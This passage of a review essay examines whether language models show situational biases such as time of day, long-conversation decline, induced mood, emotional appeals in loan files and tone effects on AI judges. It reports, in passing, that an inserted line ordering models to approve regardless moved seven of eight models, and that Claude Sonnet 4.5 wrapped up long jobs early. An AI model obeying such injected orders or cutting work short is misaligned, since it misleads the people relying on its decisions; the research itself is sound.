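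The alcohol prompt also specified a loose, conversational style, and the model used it. Such a prompt is a much stronger cue than a timestamp because it is close to an instruction to act drunk. A prompt that said "you are exhausted" might similarly lead the model to act tired, and an experimenter would have to count missing answers separately to tell whether its reasoning had got worse.

### Querying a model at a late hour

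If the prompt doesn't mention the time, a model receives the same tokens at 1 a.m. as at 10 a.m. It has no internal clock, so any daily rhythm in its answers would have to come from the system around it.

*Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, by Paul Tschisgale and Peter Wulff, reports daily and weekly rhythms in GPT-4o's scores. They sent a fixed version of the model the same question ten times every three hours from August to October 2025, and collected 6,930 answers. The question came from the German Physics Olympiad and asked which of four statements about batteries and light bulbs were correct. An answer earned a quarter of a point for each statement the model judged correctly, and the average score was 0.63.

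Tschisgale and Wulff averaged each batch of ten answers and applied Fourier analysis, which breaks a series down into waves of different lengths. Six waves stood out, with periods from 8.6 hours to 7.3 days. Together they accounted for 20.3% of the variance in the averaged scores, and their combined curve varied by 0.139 points from lowest to highest. None of the six had a period of 24 hours. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that this is because the daily rhythm differs between weekdays and weekends. Mixing a daily and a weekly cycle produces waves at 1 + 1/7 and 1 − 1/7 cycles per day, which have periods of 21 and 28 hours. One of the six waves had a period of 21.0 hours, but the closest to 28 hours was 30.9.

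This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The analysis covered about 88 frequencies, and each had a 5% chance of standing out even if there was no rhythm. Chance alone would produce four or five such waves on average, and six or more over a quarter of the time.

The scores also leave little room for a rhythm. Individual answers had a standard deviation of 0.260, so averages of ten would vary even if the model never changed:

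- Standard deviation of the averages expected from random sampling alone: 0.260 ÷ √10 = 0.082
- Actual standard deviation, worked out from the reported strength of the six waves: 0.083
- Standard deviation expected if a real rhythm added 20.3% of the variance: 0.091

Chance could therefore produce nearly all the variation when answers are sampled ten at a time. A small rhythm could still exist, but these data don't establish one, and they cover only one question.

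Such a rhythm would be plausible, though. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that it comes from server load. When many people use a service at once, the provider may save computing power by shortening prompts or sending requests to a compressed copy of the model, and either could make answers worse. Zahran and colleagues found that the number of prompts processed at once can itself change answers, so load could matter even if the provider did nothing deliberate. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which of these things happened to GPT-4o. Tschisgale and Wulff did not test their explanation, but they propose running a model on a private machine, where a rhythm caused by other people's requests should disappear.

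Even a large rhythm of this sort would come from the way people's working hours affect demand on the servers, not from anything the model had learned from text, so it would not be an inherited bias. It could also run opposite to human tiredness, with the best answers at 4 a.m., when fewer people are online.

A model may be given the date without the user's knowledge. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's programming interface and got the right answer without having supplied it. Writing his own system prompt did not remove the date. A model can work out the day of the week from the date, so a weekly pattern in its answers might come from the hidden prompt. But the hidden prompt that another user extracted contained no hour, and a date alone cannot produce a rise and fall within one day. If a provider did add the hour, a model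 queried late would also be told that it was late, and an outside observer could not separate the effect of the hour itself from the effect of being told it.

### Deep into a long conversation

Much stronger evidence shows that models do worse in long conversations, which is the closest of the three cases to a worker getting tired. But the decline often starts too early to resemble tiredness. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions for six kinds of task into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one per turn. Fifteen models averaged 90% when they received the whole instruction at once and 65% when it came in pieces. A drop appeared even in conversations of two turns. The models tended to guess the missing details, offer a full solution too soon and then rely on it after new information had made it wrong, a mistake people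 can also make when they aren't tired.

Newer models still have the problem. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) found that frontier models perform worse when users clarify or revise what they want, and that this decline can persist or grow as the conversation continues.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, looked for a decline in accuracy on a task that needs no guessing. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached. Every turn named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The models' accuracy on individual steps fell as the task went on. This decline is separate from the higher chance of making at least one mistake in a longer task. A model that gets 99% of steps right throughout has an 86% chance of completing 15 steps without a mistake, but only a 37% chance of completing 100.

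To find out why, the team rewrote the conversation history. When they replaced the model's earlier answers with correct ones, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. Inserting mistakes lowered accuracy at that turn, and more mistakes lowered it further. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*, in which a model trained to continue text follows a record full of errors with more errors. Imitation may well be involved, as with the chess model that played badly when its estimate of the player's skill dropped, but the model responds to a run of mistakes, not a sign of tiredness. The team also notes that people usually get better at a task with practice. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong.

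### A long run of verdicts

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) reports the experiment most like the parole hearings. Temkit asked 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, for yes-or-no judgements about whether code was ready to use, a comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. The models judged each item either in a fresh conversation or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier judgements. The earlier judgements changed a model's most common answer in 15.3% of comparisons, and the average shift was about five percentage points.

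The direction of the shift is unclear. Temkit describes it as a drift towards "no", which would fit the account of tired judges, but by the paper's own definition of its score, the reported numbers mean that "no" became less common. In a separate check of two models' word probabilities, "yes" became more likely after either kind of history.

The effect of length is clearer. Five earlier judgements shifted the verdicts about as much as fifty, whereas fatigue should increase with each judgement. One small model, Llama 3.2 3B, did shift somewhat further by the fiftieth turn in the probability check. Fifty quiz questions, such as asking for the capital of France, had much less effect than fifty judgements. Decision fatigue could explain that difference, but it would not easily explain a shift that is already complete after five judgements. A model probably picks up a standard or a style from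 just a few earlier verdicts.

One of Temkit's other tests has the same problem that critics found in the parole study. Three models judged 21 items in a row, with the clearly good items first and the clearly bad ones last. The share of "no" answers rose from 7% to 100% by the fourteenth position, but a perfect judge would also have said "no" more often towards the end. When he mixed the items, he found no significant trend over the session.

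Medical conversations raise a similar difficulty. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on a patient's first question to 59.0 on the next. GPT-4o's and Gemini's scores levelled off after their first drop, while Llama's fell at every turn. But follow-up questions may be harder, and only 40 of the 238 conversations reached a sixth question, so the later averages come from an unusual set of patients.

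### More text to attend to

Length can also hurt a model's performance when the conversation contains no earlier mistakes or verdicts. A model's *attention* gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If the weights were equal, a 100-token instruction would get 10% of the total in a 1,000-token conversation and 1% in a 10,000-token one. Real models don't spread attention evenly, but the instruction still competes with more text in a longer conversation.

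Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, combined this loss of attention with two other signals to make a "fatigue index": how far the model's internal state has moved from where it was at the end of the prompt, and whether its next-word predictions have become too certain or too uncertain. In nine fairly small models, the index predicted repetition and falling task performance. This only partly resembles human fatigue, which builds up as a person works. When the researchers padded the prompt with neutral filler, to 1,446 tokens, the model's attention to the instruction was near zero from the first words of the answer.

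The problem persists in larger models. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses among fixed options, and found that all three lost accuracy as the input grew. They made least use of evidence in the middle of the text. A loan model's decision could therefore depend more on where a missed payment appears in a long file than on how many files the model has already seen.

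Among language models, speech models behave most like a person getting tired. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (2026), MiniCPM-o 4.5 typically took 0.39 seconds to reply in the first minute of a conversation and 1.89 seconds after eight minutes. Another model, Moshi, failed to reply in time in 12.7% of cases during the eighth minute and 70.2% during the ninth. People also slow down when they are tired, but few deteriorate this much within ten minutes of casual conversation.

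### Does a break help?

Rest can help a tired person recover, but a pause has no effect on a model, because its next answer depends on the same text when the conversation resumes. If the bank stopped at file 200 and continued after lunch, the previous 200 files would still be in the conversation when the model read file 201.

Removing earlier text from the conversation can help. Sinha and colleagues reduced self-conditioning by deleting the earlier turns, and Temkit recommends a fresh conversation for every important judgement, which removes the history that causes the shift. That would be easy for loan files, because one applicant's file has no bearing on the next, but it is harder when later work depends on earlier work. In *FronTalk* (2026), a test of building websites through conversation, cutting the retained context to 10,000 tokens raised one of Claude Sonnet 4's scores from 42.0 to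 47.8, still below the 76.1 it scored when given the task in a single turn.

Anthropic found a habit that looks even more human in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. On long programming jobs, the model began to wrap up early as it approached what it took to be the limit on the length of its context, which the company's engineers called "context anxiety". Replacing the earlier conversation with a summary did not stop this, but starting a new session with written notes about the work so far did. The habit seems to depend on the model's estimate of how much room is left, so it is more like a worker rushing a job before closing time than one who is exhausted. *Scaling Managed Agents*, also from Anthropic, reports that the behaviour was gone when the engineers ran Claude Opus 4.5 in the same setup, and that the fresh starts were no longer useful.

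## Induced mood and emotional stories

A message can state a reviewer's mood directly, whereas a timestamp only hints at it. For example, the clerk who sends the loan file might mention that she is furious after a row with her neighbour. Her mood is incidental because the row has nothing to do with the applicant. The applicant's letter could also be emotional, either because it describes an eviction or because it simply sounds angry. Researchers have tested both kinds of emotional text on models, with very different results.

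Psychologists often study incidental mood by asking people to recall or imagine an emotional event, as Schwarz and Clore did, and then giving them an unrelated task. In the version for language models, the model writes or reads an emotional passage, which stays in the prompt during the task.

### Anxiety scores and biased answers

In *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*, Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023) asked twelve models to rate the 21 statements in a psychiatric questionnaire, such as "I feel agonized over my problems", from "almost never" to "almost always". They dropped six models whose answers depended too much on the wording or on the order of the options. The other six included GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude-1, all now obsolete.

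GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then wrote passages of about 100 words, either about something that made the writer anxious or, as a neutral comparison, about a fact the writer knew. All six models scored higher on the questionnaire after an anxious passage than after a neutral one. This result is unsurprising by itself, because a person who has just described a fear is likely to report worrying often, and a model trained to continue text should answer the same way.

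The more interesting test was whether the anxious passages affected an unrelated task. Coda-Forno and colleagues used questions that don't contain enough information to answer. In one, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book an Uber, and the model has to say who was not comfortable using the phone. The right answer is that nobody can tell. The team counted naming either person as biased, even the grandson, so the test measured willingness to guess as much as prejudice.

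Both anxious and neutral passages increased biased answers compared with no passage. In a regression that also included the questionnaire score, anxious passages multiplied the odds of a biased answer by about 1.9 and neutral passages by about 2.0, so most of the increase came from putting any passage before the question. Biased answers were slightly more common after passages that produced higher anxiety scores (p = 0.02), so anxiety may have had a small effect of its own. GPT-4 and Claude-1 did not show this pattern. They gave less than half as many biased answers as the other models. OpenAI had accidentally included the benchmark in GPT-4's training data, so GPT-4 may have learned the right answers.

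Three of these researchers also worked on a later study of GPT-4, *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues, 2025). It found that traumatic stories raised the anxiety the model reported, and that mindfulness exercises then lowered it, though not to its original level. The partial recovery can be explained without supposing that the model felt anything, because the traumatic story stayed in the prompt when the calming text was added, and the model was continuing a text that contained both.

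A questionnaire score measures only what the model writes about itself. According to a University of Zurich news release on the study, it was not yet known how a system's "emotional stability" affects its performance.

### Anger and the Iowa Gambling Task

In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an emotional passage changes a model's choices. They used the Iowa Gambling Task, which psychologists designed to study poor decision-making in people with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex. A player starts with a loan of 2,000 points and makes 100 picks from four decks of cards. Two decks pay 100 points per pick but carry penalties that outweigh the gains in the long run. The other two pay 50 but have smaller losses, so they make a net gain. The player has to learn from the results which decks are good. The usual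 score is the number of picks from good decks minus the number from bad ones.

Mood seems to affect how people learn this game. Ho and colleagues cite a 2008 study by De Vries, Holland and Witteman in which happy people's results improved sharply early on and sad people's improved more gradually.

To induce an emotion, the researchers asked a model to describe a scene that would make it feel, for example, very angry, without naming the emotion. In one scene, a friend loses a job to someone who never contributed anything, and the employer makes a sarcastic remark about it. They then inserted the scene into the conversation as the model's own answer to "How are you feeling right now?" and explained the game.

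In the two main checks of the scenes, six models rated how pleasant and how intense the emotion in each scene was, and three people sorted 80 scenes into anger, anxiety, sadness and happiness. The people got 73, 76 and 79 right, so the scenes clearly expressed the intended emotions. But the models were explicitly told to rate the emotion expressed in the text, not their own. The checks show that a model can write an angry scene, but not that the model was then in an angry state.

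Two of the six models gave overlapping ratings to anger and sadness, so Ho and colleagues continued with the other four, all open models with 4 to 20 billion parameters. Each model played using three programs, or *agents*. The Query agent supplied a list of past results before every choice, the ReAct agent added a short piece of reasoning, and the Reflexion agent had the model keep and revise a note about its strategy. Reflexion's learning curve came closest to the human one.

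Ho and colleagues mainly compared games that began with an angry scene with games that began with no scene, using four measures of performance for each of the 12 combinations of model and agent. Only two of the 48 differences were statistically significant, about as many as chance alone would produce (48 × 0.05 = 2.4). They concluded that, unlike in people, induced emotion does not significantly bias the decisions on average.

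This does not show that emotion has no effect. With 18 games per condition, a single comparison can reliably detect only an effect of about d = 0.7 or more. Also, over the first 40 rounds, the score was lower with the angry scene in nine of the 12 combinations, unchanged in one and higher in two. The average difference was −2.1. Swapping a good pick for a bad one lowers the score by 2, so this amounts to about one more bad pick in 40. Treating the combinations as independent gives a rough 95% interval of −4.8 to 0.7, so anger may have done slight harm or none.

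Anger had clearer effects in particular situations. With the Reflexion agent, games with an angry scene tended to follow the pattern of their first 20 rounds more closely. If those rounds had gone badly, GPT-oss-20b recovered less in the next 20 with the angry scene than without it. Ho and colleagues describe this as reduced sensitivity to penalties, but it could equally be general persistence, which would help after a good start and hurt after a bad one, and so mostly cancel out in the average. The pattern was statistically significant only in GPT-oss-20b, though Qwen3-4B showed a weak version.

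The other effect was on early exploration, measured as the number of different decks a model tried in the first ten rounds. With the Query agent, anger clearly reduced it in both Qwen models (d of −0.85 and −0.87), but exploration rose in GPT-oss-20b (0.33) and Llama 3.1 8B (0.56). Anger also made Qwen2.5-7B settle on one deck about 11 rounds sooner. That difference had a p value of 0.0003, so it is unlikely to be due to chance even though 12 comparisons were made. In GPT-oss-20b, anger delayed settling.

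The effect reversed from one model to another, so it looks more like prompt sensitivity than a human habit of deciding rashly when angry that all the models had learned. The experiment also had no games that began with a neutral scene of the same length, a comparison that was very informative in the anxiety study. Without it, we can't tell whether Qwen2.5-7B might have settled on a deck just as early after a neutral passage of a hundred words, about gardening for example.

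### Emotion inside the network

Research on the internal workings of models suggests that an induced mood involves more than associations between words, such as "furious" and "betrayal" often appearing near other angry words. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) traced the expression of six basic emotions to particular neurons and attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Adjusting these neurons and heads controlled the emotion in a model's writing more accurately than asking for that emotion in the prompt. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) also reports changing the emotion of a text by steering a model's internal representations. The method worked in several languages, though less well in Hindi, and less consistently for subtler emotions such as envy.

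These results show that models represent emotion as something more general than a list of words. But both studies concerned the emotion in a text. A novelist can write a furious character without gambling recklessly, and the representations that make a model's prose angry might likewise have no influence on which deck of cards it picks.

Researchers could find out by combining the two methods. They could activate a model's representation of anger directly, with no story in the prompt, and have the model play the Iowa Gambling Task. If its choices changed, the length or content of a story could not be the reason. They would also need to activate an unrelated representation equally strongly for comparison, since any large disturbance inside the model may make it play worse.

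### A hardship story in a mortgage file

Emotion from the applicant raises a different question, because the model has to read the applicant's material to decide the case. *The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on nine cases from lending, emergency triage and university grade appeals. Each case had explicit rules that determined the right answer.

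One case concerned an applicant for a mortgage refinance with a credit score of 672, when the rules required at least 680. The models saw three kinds of prompt:

- **Emotional story.** The applicant describes insecure housing and personal danger. The score is still 672, so the right answer is to refuse.
- **Neutral text.** A passage about something irrelevant, such as a botanical garden, replaces the story. Its length is within 10% of the story's, and the right answer is again to refuse.
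- **Changed evidence.** The score rises to 700, so the right answer is to approve.

The neutral text controls for the effect of adding words, which undermined the anxiety experiment, because any such effect should appear in both of the first two versions. The changed evidence helps detect a model that looks unbiased only because it refuses everybody.

Across all nine cases, favourable decisions were 0.1 percentage points less common with an emotional story than with neutral text (95% interval −1.7 to 1.4). Chun and Elkins give the effect size as h = 0.003, compared with 0.3 to 0.8 for people. More intense stories did not have larger effects. The decision differed between the two versions in 2.9% of matched pairs, about equally often in each direction. The models responded correctly to changed evidence 82% of the time, and almost always in the financial and medical cases. Most failures were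 in grade appeals that depended on whether a student's documentation was good enough.

The story may have had little effect because the prompts labelled it inadmissible and told the models to ignore it. Chun and Elkins therefore removed that instruction, and the difference was still only 1.0 point. In a harder version, they also deleted the rules against considering personal stories and placed the story among the facts of the case. Favourable decisions then rose by 2.4 points, with an interval from −1.1 to 5.8. They describe this as negligible, but the interval extends well beyond the 3-point margin they had chosen for a negligible effect.

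DeepSeek R1, whose reasoning is visible, mentioned the emotional material in every trace that the researchers examined, then dismissed it as irrelevant before applying the rules. A direct instruction had a much larger effect than the stories. Adding a line that told the model to approve regardless raised approvals by 51 points, and seven of the eight models complied.

Emotional stories may have a larger effect where the rules leave more room for interpretation. Chun and Elkins added three ambiguous cases, one of which depended on whether a student had made "substantial progress". In that case, the emotional story raised approvals by 8.2 points, but the interval ran from −1.5 to 17.9, so the rise could be due to chance. In a separate set of five immigration cases, the average effect was 0.8 points and statistically significant. Llama-3-8B accounted for much of it, with a rise of 6.1 points.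 Yet accounts of torture and persecution had no effect in a case about an asylum deadline.

The comparison with people is the weakest part of the study. Nobody gave these nine cases to human decision-makers. The human figures come from experiments on framing, in which people choose differently when the same outcomes sound like gains or like losses, and from 48 studies of jurors told to disregard inadmissible evidence. Inadmissible evidence can still be a clue to guilt, as an unlawfully obtained confession might be, whereas a hardship story does not change a credit score. A human clerk who only had to compare 672 with 680 might also refuse almost every time. Chun and Elkins call a human study of the same cases the most important next step.

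Their headline ratio of about 100 to 1 is also more precise than the data allow. A difference of 1.7 points, at the edge of the interval, corresponds to an h of about 0.04. The models' effect is therefore at most an eighth of the lowest human figure, which is still a large gap if the comparison is fair.

A model's wording can change even when its decision doesn't. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, the emotional stories barely altered the length of the answers, but those answers had to follow a fixed format. Free-form medical advice is more responsive. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* reports on three models' advice to patients with an unruptured brain aneurysm. Gemini 3 Pro opened with empathy in 85% of replies to patients who feared a rupture and 40% of replies to those who feared the treatment. It also put its recommendation first much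 less often for patients who feared a rupture. Such changes may be good bedside manner, since a patient's fears should affect how a doctor talks to them.

### An angry answer in front of an AI judge

Tone has a much larger effect when the model is evaluating the text written in that tone. Developers often use language models as judges that pick the better of two answers to a question. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested seven such judges in October 2026, using an existing set of 150 mathematics and science questions. Each question had two correct answers, one clearer and more coherent than the other. GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten the answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, with instructions to keep the content and length the same.

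The table shows how often each judge picked the better answer, in per cent.

| Judge | Original answers | Emotional tone on the better answer | Emotional tone on the worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87 | 71 | 82 |
| GPT-4o | 99 | 38 | 99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97 | 27 | 99 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99 | 30 | 99 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97 | 42 | 98 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98 | 38 | 99 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94 | 18 | 98 |

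For the five judges from 2026, median accuracy fell from 97% to 30% when the better answer was emotional. That is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the judges were choosing against the emotional answer. Making the worse answer emotional did not reduce accuracy, because the judges already rejected it. Lukassen and colleagues found the same pattern in Jev and seven similar models that choose among fixed options, whose median accuracy fell from 99% to 42%.

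A cheerful tone counted against an answer, though less than a sad, angry or fearful one. The typical 2026 judge kept its verdict 56% of the time when the better answer was made cheerful, and 20% to 25% of the time when it was given one of the other tones. This doesn't look like a mood spreading from the text to the judge, because cheerful answers should then have been rated higher.

It's also debatable whether the judges were wrong. They were told to ignore the answers' order and length and the assistants' names, but not the tone. One angry rewrite includes the line "Do I have to spell it out for you?" before adding up the prices of two cars. A teacher comparing it with a polite solution might well mark it down, and helpfulness was one of the judges' criteria.

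The two original answers differed mainly in clarity, and rewriting an answer as an outburst probably makes it less clear. Some rewrites changed nearly every judge's verdict and others changed almost none, which would make sense if some damaged the answer more than others. Lukassen and colleagues point out that only human judgements of the same pairs could show whether this is why. Without them, the experiment shows that current models react strongly to tone, but not that they react more than people do or that the reaction is a mistake.

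### Reports and reviews that should not count

In *Reading Too Much into Context* (September 2026), Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu gave eight models 24 everyday choices at work, each between a more cautious option and a less cautious one, such as checking something again or going ahead. Before each choice, the models read a short account of other events that had gone badly, with defects and delays, or well, with reliable results and prompt deliveries. The paper reported large effects from these accounts, though they were neither what the models were judging nor an appeal from anyone involved.

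When the models read no account beforehand, they picked the less cautious option 43% of the time. Accounts of failure lowered this rate by 25 percentage points on average, and accounts of success raised it by 25. The largest effect was in GPT-5.6 Sol, whose rate fell from 50% to less than 1% after it read about failures. Claude Opus 4.7's rate moved by about 40 points in each direction.

Zheng and colleagues use "negative" and "positive" to describe the reported events, not the model's emotional state. The distinction matters because a report of defects can give a cautious person a reason to check again, even if the report is about something else. These choices had no single correct answer, so a reasonable person might give such a report some weight. A shift of 50 points still seems excessive for one anecdote.

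In a shopping experiment, Zheng and colleagues asked five open models to choose the cheapest product that met a list of requirements, so there was a clear right answer. The prompt also contained reviews of features not on the list, such as the packaging. The researchers measured how each kind of review changed the probability of choosing the wrong product.

| Product in the review | Change after praise (points) | Change after criticism (points) |
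|---|---|---|
| Right product | +0.2 | +2.4 |
| Wrong product | +19.2 | +17.1 |

Criticising the wrong product's packaging made the models nearly as likely to choose that product as praising the packaging did. If the review's emotional tone were responsible, praise and criticism should have had opposite effects. The models seem to have favoured a product because the text drew attention to it, even when it failed one of the requirements.

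Even neutral text could shift the models' answers. In a test with real Reddit posts, an on-topic passage that took no side raised the models' preference for remote work by 7.9 points. In another test, unrelated descriptions of everyday activities made the five models more willing to accept false claims about wind energy. The same descriptions had little average effect on acceptance of true claims, but the models already accepted about 89% of those, which left less room for an increase. An experimenter who compared an emotional story only with an empty prompt could have attributed these shifts to emotion.

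Reminding a model to read critically reduced the effect of failure stories by about 37% but did not reduce the effect of success stories. Letting Qwen3-32B reason before answering made it more sensitive to the stories. Its reasoning included the caveat that the account was limited evidence, but still relied on the account.

### Why the results differ

A hardship story moved decisions by 0.1 points, while a few sentences about someone else's defects moved them by 25 points. Part of the difference comes from how close the decisions were before the text was added. Suppose, as an invented example, that an emotional text multiplies the odds of approval by 1.65.

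- Borderline applicant: approval rises from 50% to 62%.
- Applicant who clearly fails a rule: approval rises from 1% to 1.6%.

The push is equally strong in both cases, but it changes the approval rate about 20 times as much in the first. The workplace choices resembled the first case, and most of Chun and Elkins's cases resembled the second. Lukassen and colleagues could check this idea directly because the models that choose among fixed options gave probabilities. In most of their tests, irrelevant cues reversed 30% of the verdicts that a model had given with a probability below 0.6, and 3% of those above 0.9.

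An explicit rule does not always keep emotional material from changing a decision, though. The shopping task had one, and the reviews still more than doubled the probability of the wrong choice. An emotional tone also reversed verdicts that the judges had been very sure of. In both experiments the extra material belonged to one of the options, as a review of a product or the style of an answer. The hardship story, by contrast, left the credit score as the only thing to compare with the rule. The kind of output may also matter. Chun and Elkins usually had the models list the rules and facts they used, while Zheng and colleagues read the shopping choices directly from the probabilities of the two answer labels.

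The age of the models explains less. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B were tested in both studies. Their decisions changed by less than one point with a hardship story but by 15 to 26 points with accounts of failure or success, so the task must have made most of the difference. Newer models aren't steadier in general, either. Accounts of failure reduced how often the models made the less cautious choice, by an average of 14 points in the five open models and 42 points in the three proprietary ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest judge in the October test, was least affected by tone, but it was also the least accurate to start with.

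Of these cases, the clerk's own mood is closest to a situational bias, but it has the least evidence. Ho and colleagues tested four small models on a game, without a neutral story for comparison. A better experiment would vary both sources of emotion in the same loan files. The clerk's message would contain either an angry remark or a neutral one of equal length, and the applicant's letter would be either emotional or plain. The applicants would range from clear refusals to close calls, and human loan officers would decide the same files. If the clerk's anger shifted decisions on the close calls in the same direction for models and people, across many wordings, that would be good evidence of an inherited bias. An effect of the applicant's letter would be harder to interpret, because a lender may have good reasons to care about what an applicant writes.

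## When a model is asked to stand in for a person

A bank that uses a model to decide loans wants it to ignore the hour on the file and the clerk's bad mood. But a researcher who uses a model to study how clerks behave late at night, or in a bad mood, needs it to make the mistakes real clerks would make, about as often as they would. Output that matches how real people would respond in a given situation, errors included, is called a *faithful simulation*.

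Researchers already use models as cheap substitutes for survey respondents, jurors and participants in experiments. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) reviews this work and notes pointed criticism of the methods behind the most ambitious claim, that a model could "predict and simulate human behavior in any experiment expressible in language". Researchers have found that simulations can go wrong both by leaving out biases that real people have and by exaggerating them.

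### Strong correlations, doubled effects

The largest test is *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), by a team led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar. The team collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. They had GPT-4 simulate how such samples would respond in each experimental condition, then compared the simulated effects with the real ones.

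The two were strongly correlated. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of effects. The correlation stayed high for experiments that nobody had published or posted by GPT-4's training cutoff, so the model was not just remembering results.

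But the simulated effects were too large. Steve Bickley, of Queensland University of Technology, estimates that they were about twice the real size. A correlation can't reveal this, because it ignores scale. If the real effects are 1, 2 and 3 points and the model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1.

A researcher who trusted the predicted effect sizes would run experiments that are too small. Suppose tiredness shifts loan decisions by d = 0.10, but a simulation predicts d = 0.20. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20, she needs about 390 people per condition. With that many people, her chance of detecting the real effect is only about 29%.

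### Which evening felt longer?

Bao and Srikumar compared models with people on five illusions about time. They wrote pairs of short passages about events of equal length. In one pair, Emily spends the evening either polishing silverware and ironing tablecloths or lying on the floor watching a ceiling fan. They asked which evening felt longer to Emily or, in another version, which passage felt longer to read. Psychologists have found that an empty evening tends to feel longer than a busy one, but a few busy seconds feel longer than a few empty ones. The expected answer is therefore the ceiling fan in the first version and the chores in the second.

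Sixty people answered 25 questions each, going by their first impression. They gave the textbook answer significantly more often than chance in seven of the ten combinations of illusion and viewpoint. Fourteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, also leaned toward the textbook answer in all seven. On average, the models chose it 17 percentage points more often than people did (95% interval 12 to 21). For the busy and empty evenings, the gap between the two viewpoints was nearly three times as large for models as for people.

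The models might have been reacting to giveaway words such as "unfamiliar", so Bao and Srikumar had another model remove these words while keeping the events and their order. Three of the five illusions were largely unchanged. The illusion that unfamiliar tasks take longer weakened but stayed well above chance. The preference for Emily's empty evening fell towards chance, so the wording probably accounts for much of that result. In a separate analysis, controlling for 15 features of the passages, such as length, word frequency and sentiment, changed the models' rate of choosing the passage with the illusion by at most 6 points.

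The exaggeration may come from the psychological research that Qwen3-32B often cited in its reasoning. In at least one case, judging how long a task done in the wrong order felt to the person doing it, the models also favoured the textbook answer where people showed no clear preference. A model that had learned from published findings would do this, but the sample of 60 people may have been too small to show the human effect.

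However, Qwen3-32B chose the passage with the illusion in 80.7% of the traces that cited research and 81.7% of those that didn't. The smaller Qwen3-8B made similar choices without framing its reasoning in terms of research. Citing research therefore doesn't seem to produce the exaggeration. The model may still draw on the literature without mentioning it, because a reasoning trace need not reveal how the model reached its answer.

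The exaggeration could also arise without any knowledge of psychology. Suppose 60% of people think the empty evening felt longer. A model that has learned this perfectly, and always gives the most likely answer, will choose the empty evening every time. Bao and Srikumar similarly suggest that a model gives the majority's answer instead of answering like one person drawn from the crowd. They ran the open models with a setting that always picks the most probable next token, which would encourage this. Reading the models' probabilities for the two answers would show how much of the exaggeration comes from always picking the most likely one.

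The human participants read about Emily's evening rather than living through it, so they may have reported what they believe about time. The models exaggerated those beliefs, but the experiment can't show how the models' answers compare with illusions that people actually experience.

### Predicting the choices of people under strain

The closest test of a simulated tired person is in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026). It studied 1,648 people under *cognitive load*, the mental effort a task demands, which was high in this case. The load lasted minutes and the participants had not been working all day, so it differs from tiredness, but psychologists expect both to make people rely more on easy answers.

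Each person chatted with a program that asked either simple yes-or-no questions, for example about pop music, or hard ones. In the hard version, the program described four musicians in terms of one another (the third performs as often as the second but earns half as much as the first) and asked the person to remember the details of the fourth. People rated the hard version much more demanding (d = 0.85 to 1.08).

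The program then changed the subject and posed one of six choices. Three tested framing. In one, 100 people are trapped in a tunnel, and the same plan is described as one that either "saves 25" or lets "75 die". The other three tested *status quo bias*, a preference for whichever option is presented as the current arrangement.

Models received each person's demographic details and the conversation up to the choice, and had to predict what that person chose. The table gives GPT-4.1's accuracy and the size of each bias, in Cohen's h, after the simple and the hard conversation. The figures for the model's biases are from the plainest prompt, which told it only that it was a participant in a research study.

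| Choice | Correct predictions | Human bias, simple → hard | GPT-4.1's bias, simple → hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue plan (framing) | 60% | 0.21 → 0.73 | 1.77 → 2.45 |
| Restaurant (framing) | 48% | 0.29 → 0.14 | 0.65 → 0.24 |
| Bus or car (framing) | 63% | 0.23 → 0.57 | 2.22 → 1.98 |
| Budget (status quo) | 72% | 0.78 → 0.79 | 1.50 → 0.89 |
| Investment (status quo) | 76% | 0.08 → 0.04 | 0.15 → 0.01 |
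| College job (status quo) | 53% | 0.46 → 0.58 | 2.78 → 2.77 |

Guessing between two options would be right about half the time, so the predictions for the restaurant and the college job were nearly worthless. Including the conversation helped with some choices, raising accuracy on the bus-or-car question from 47% with demographic details alone to 63%. But accuracy barely changed when Pilli and Nallur replaced the person's replies with random text. The model was using the program's side of the conversation, so it had not worked out from the replies how a particular person was coping.

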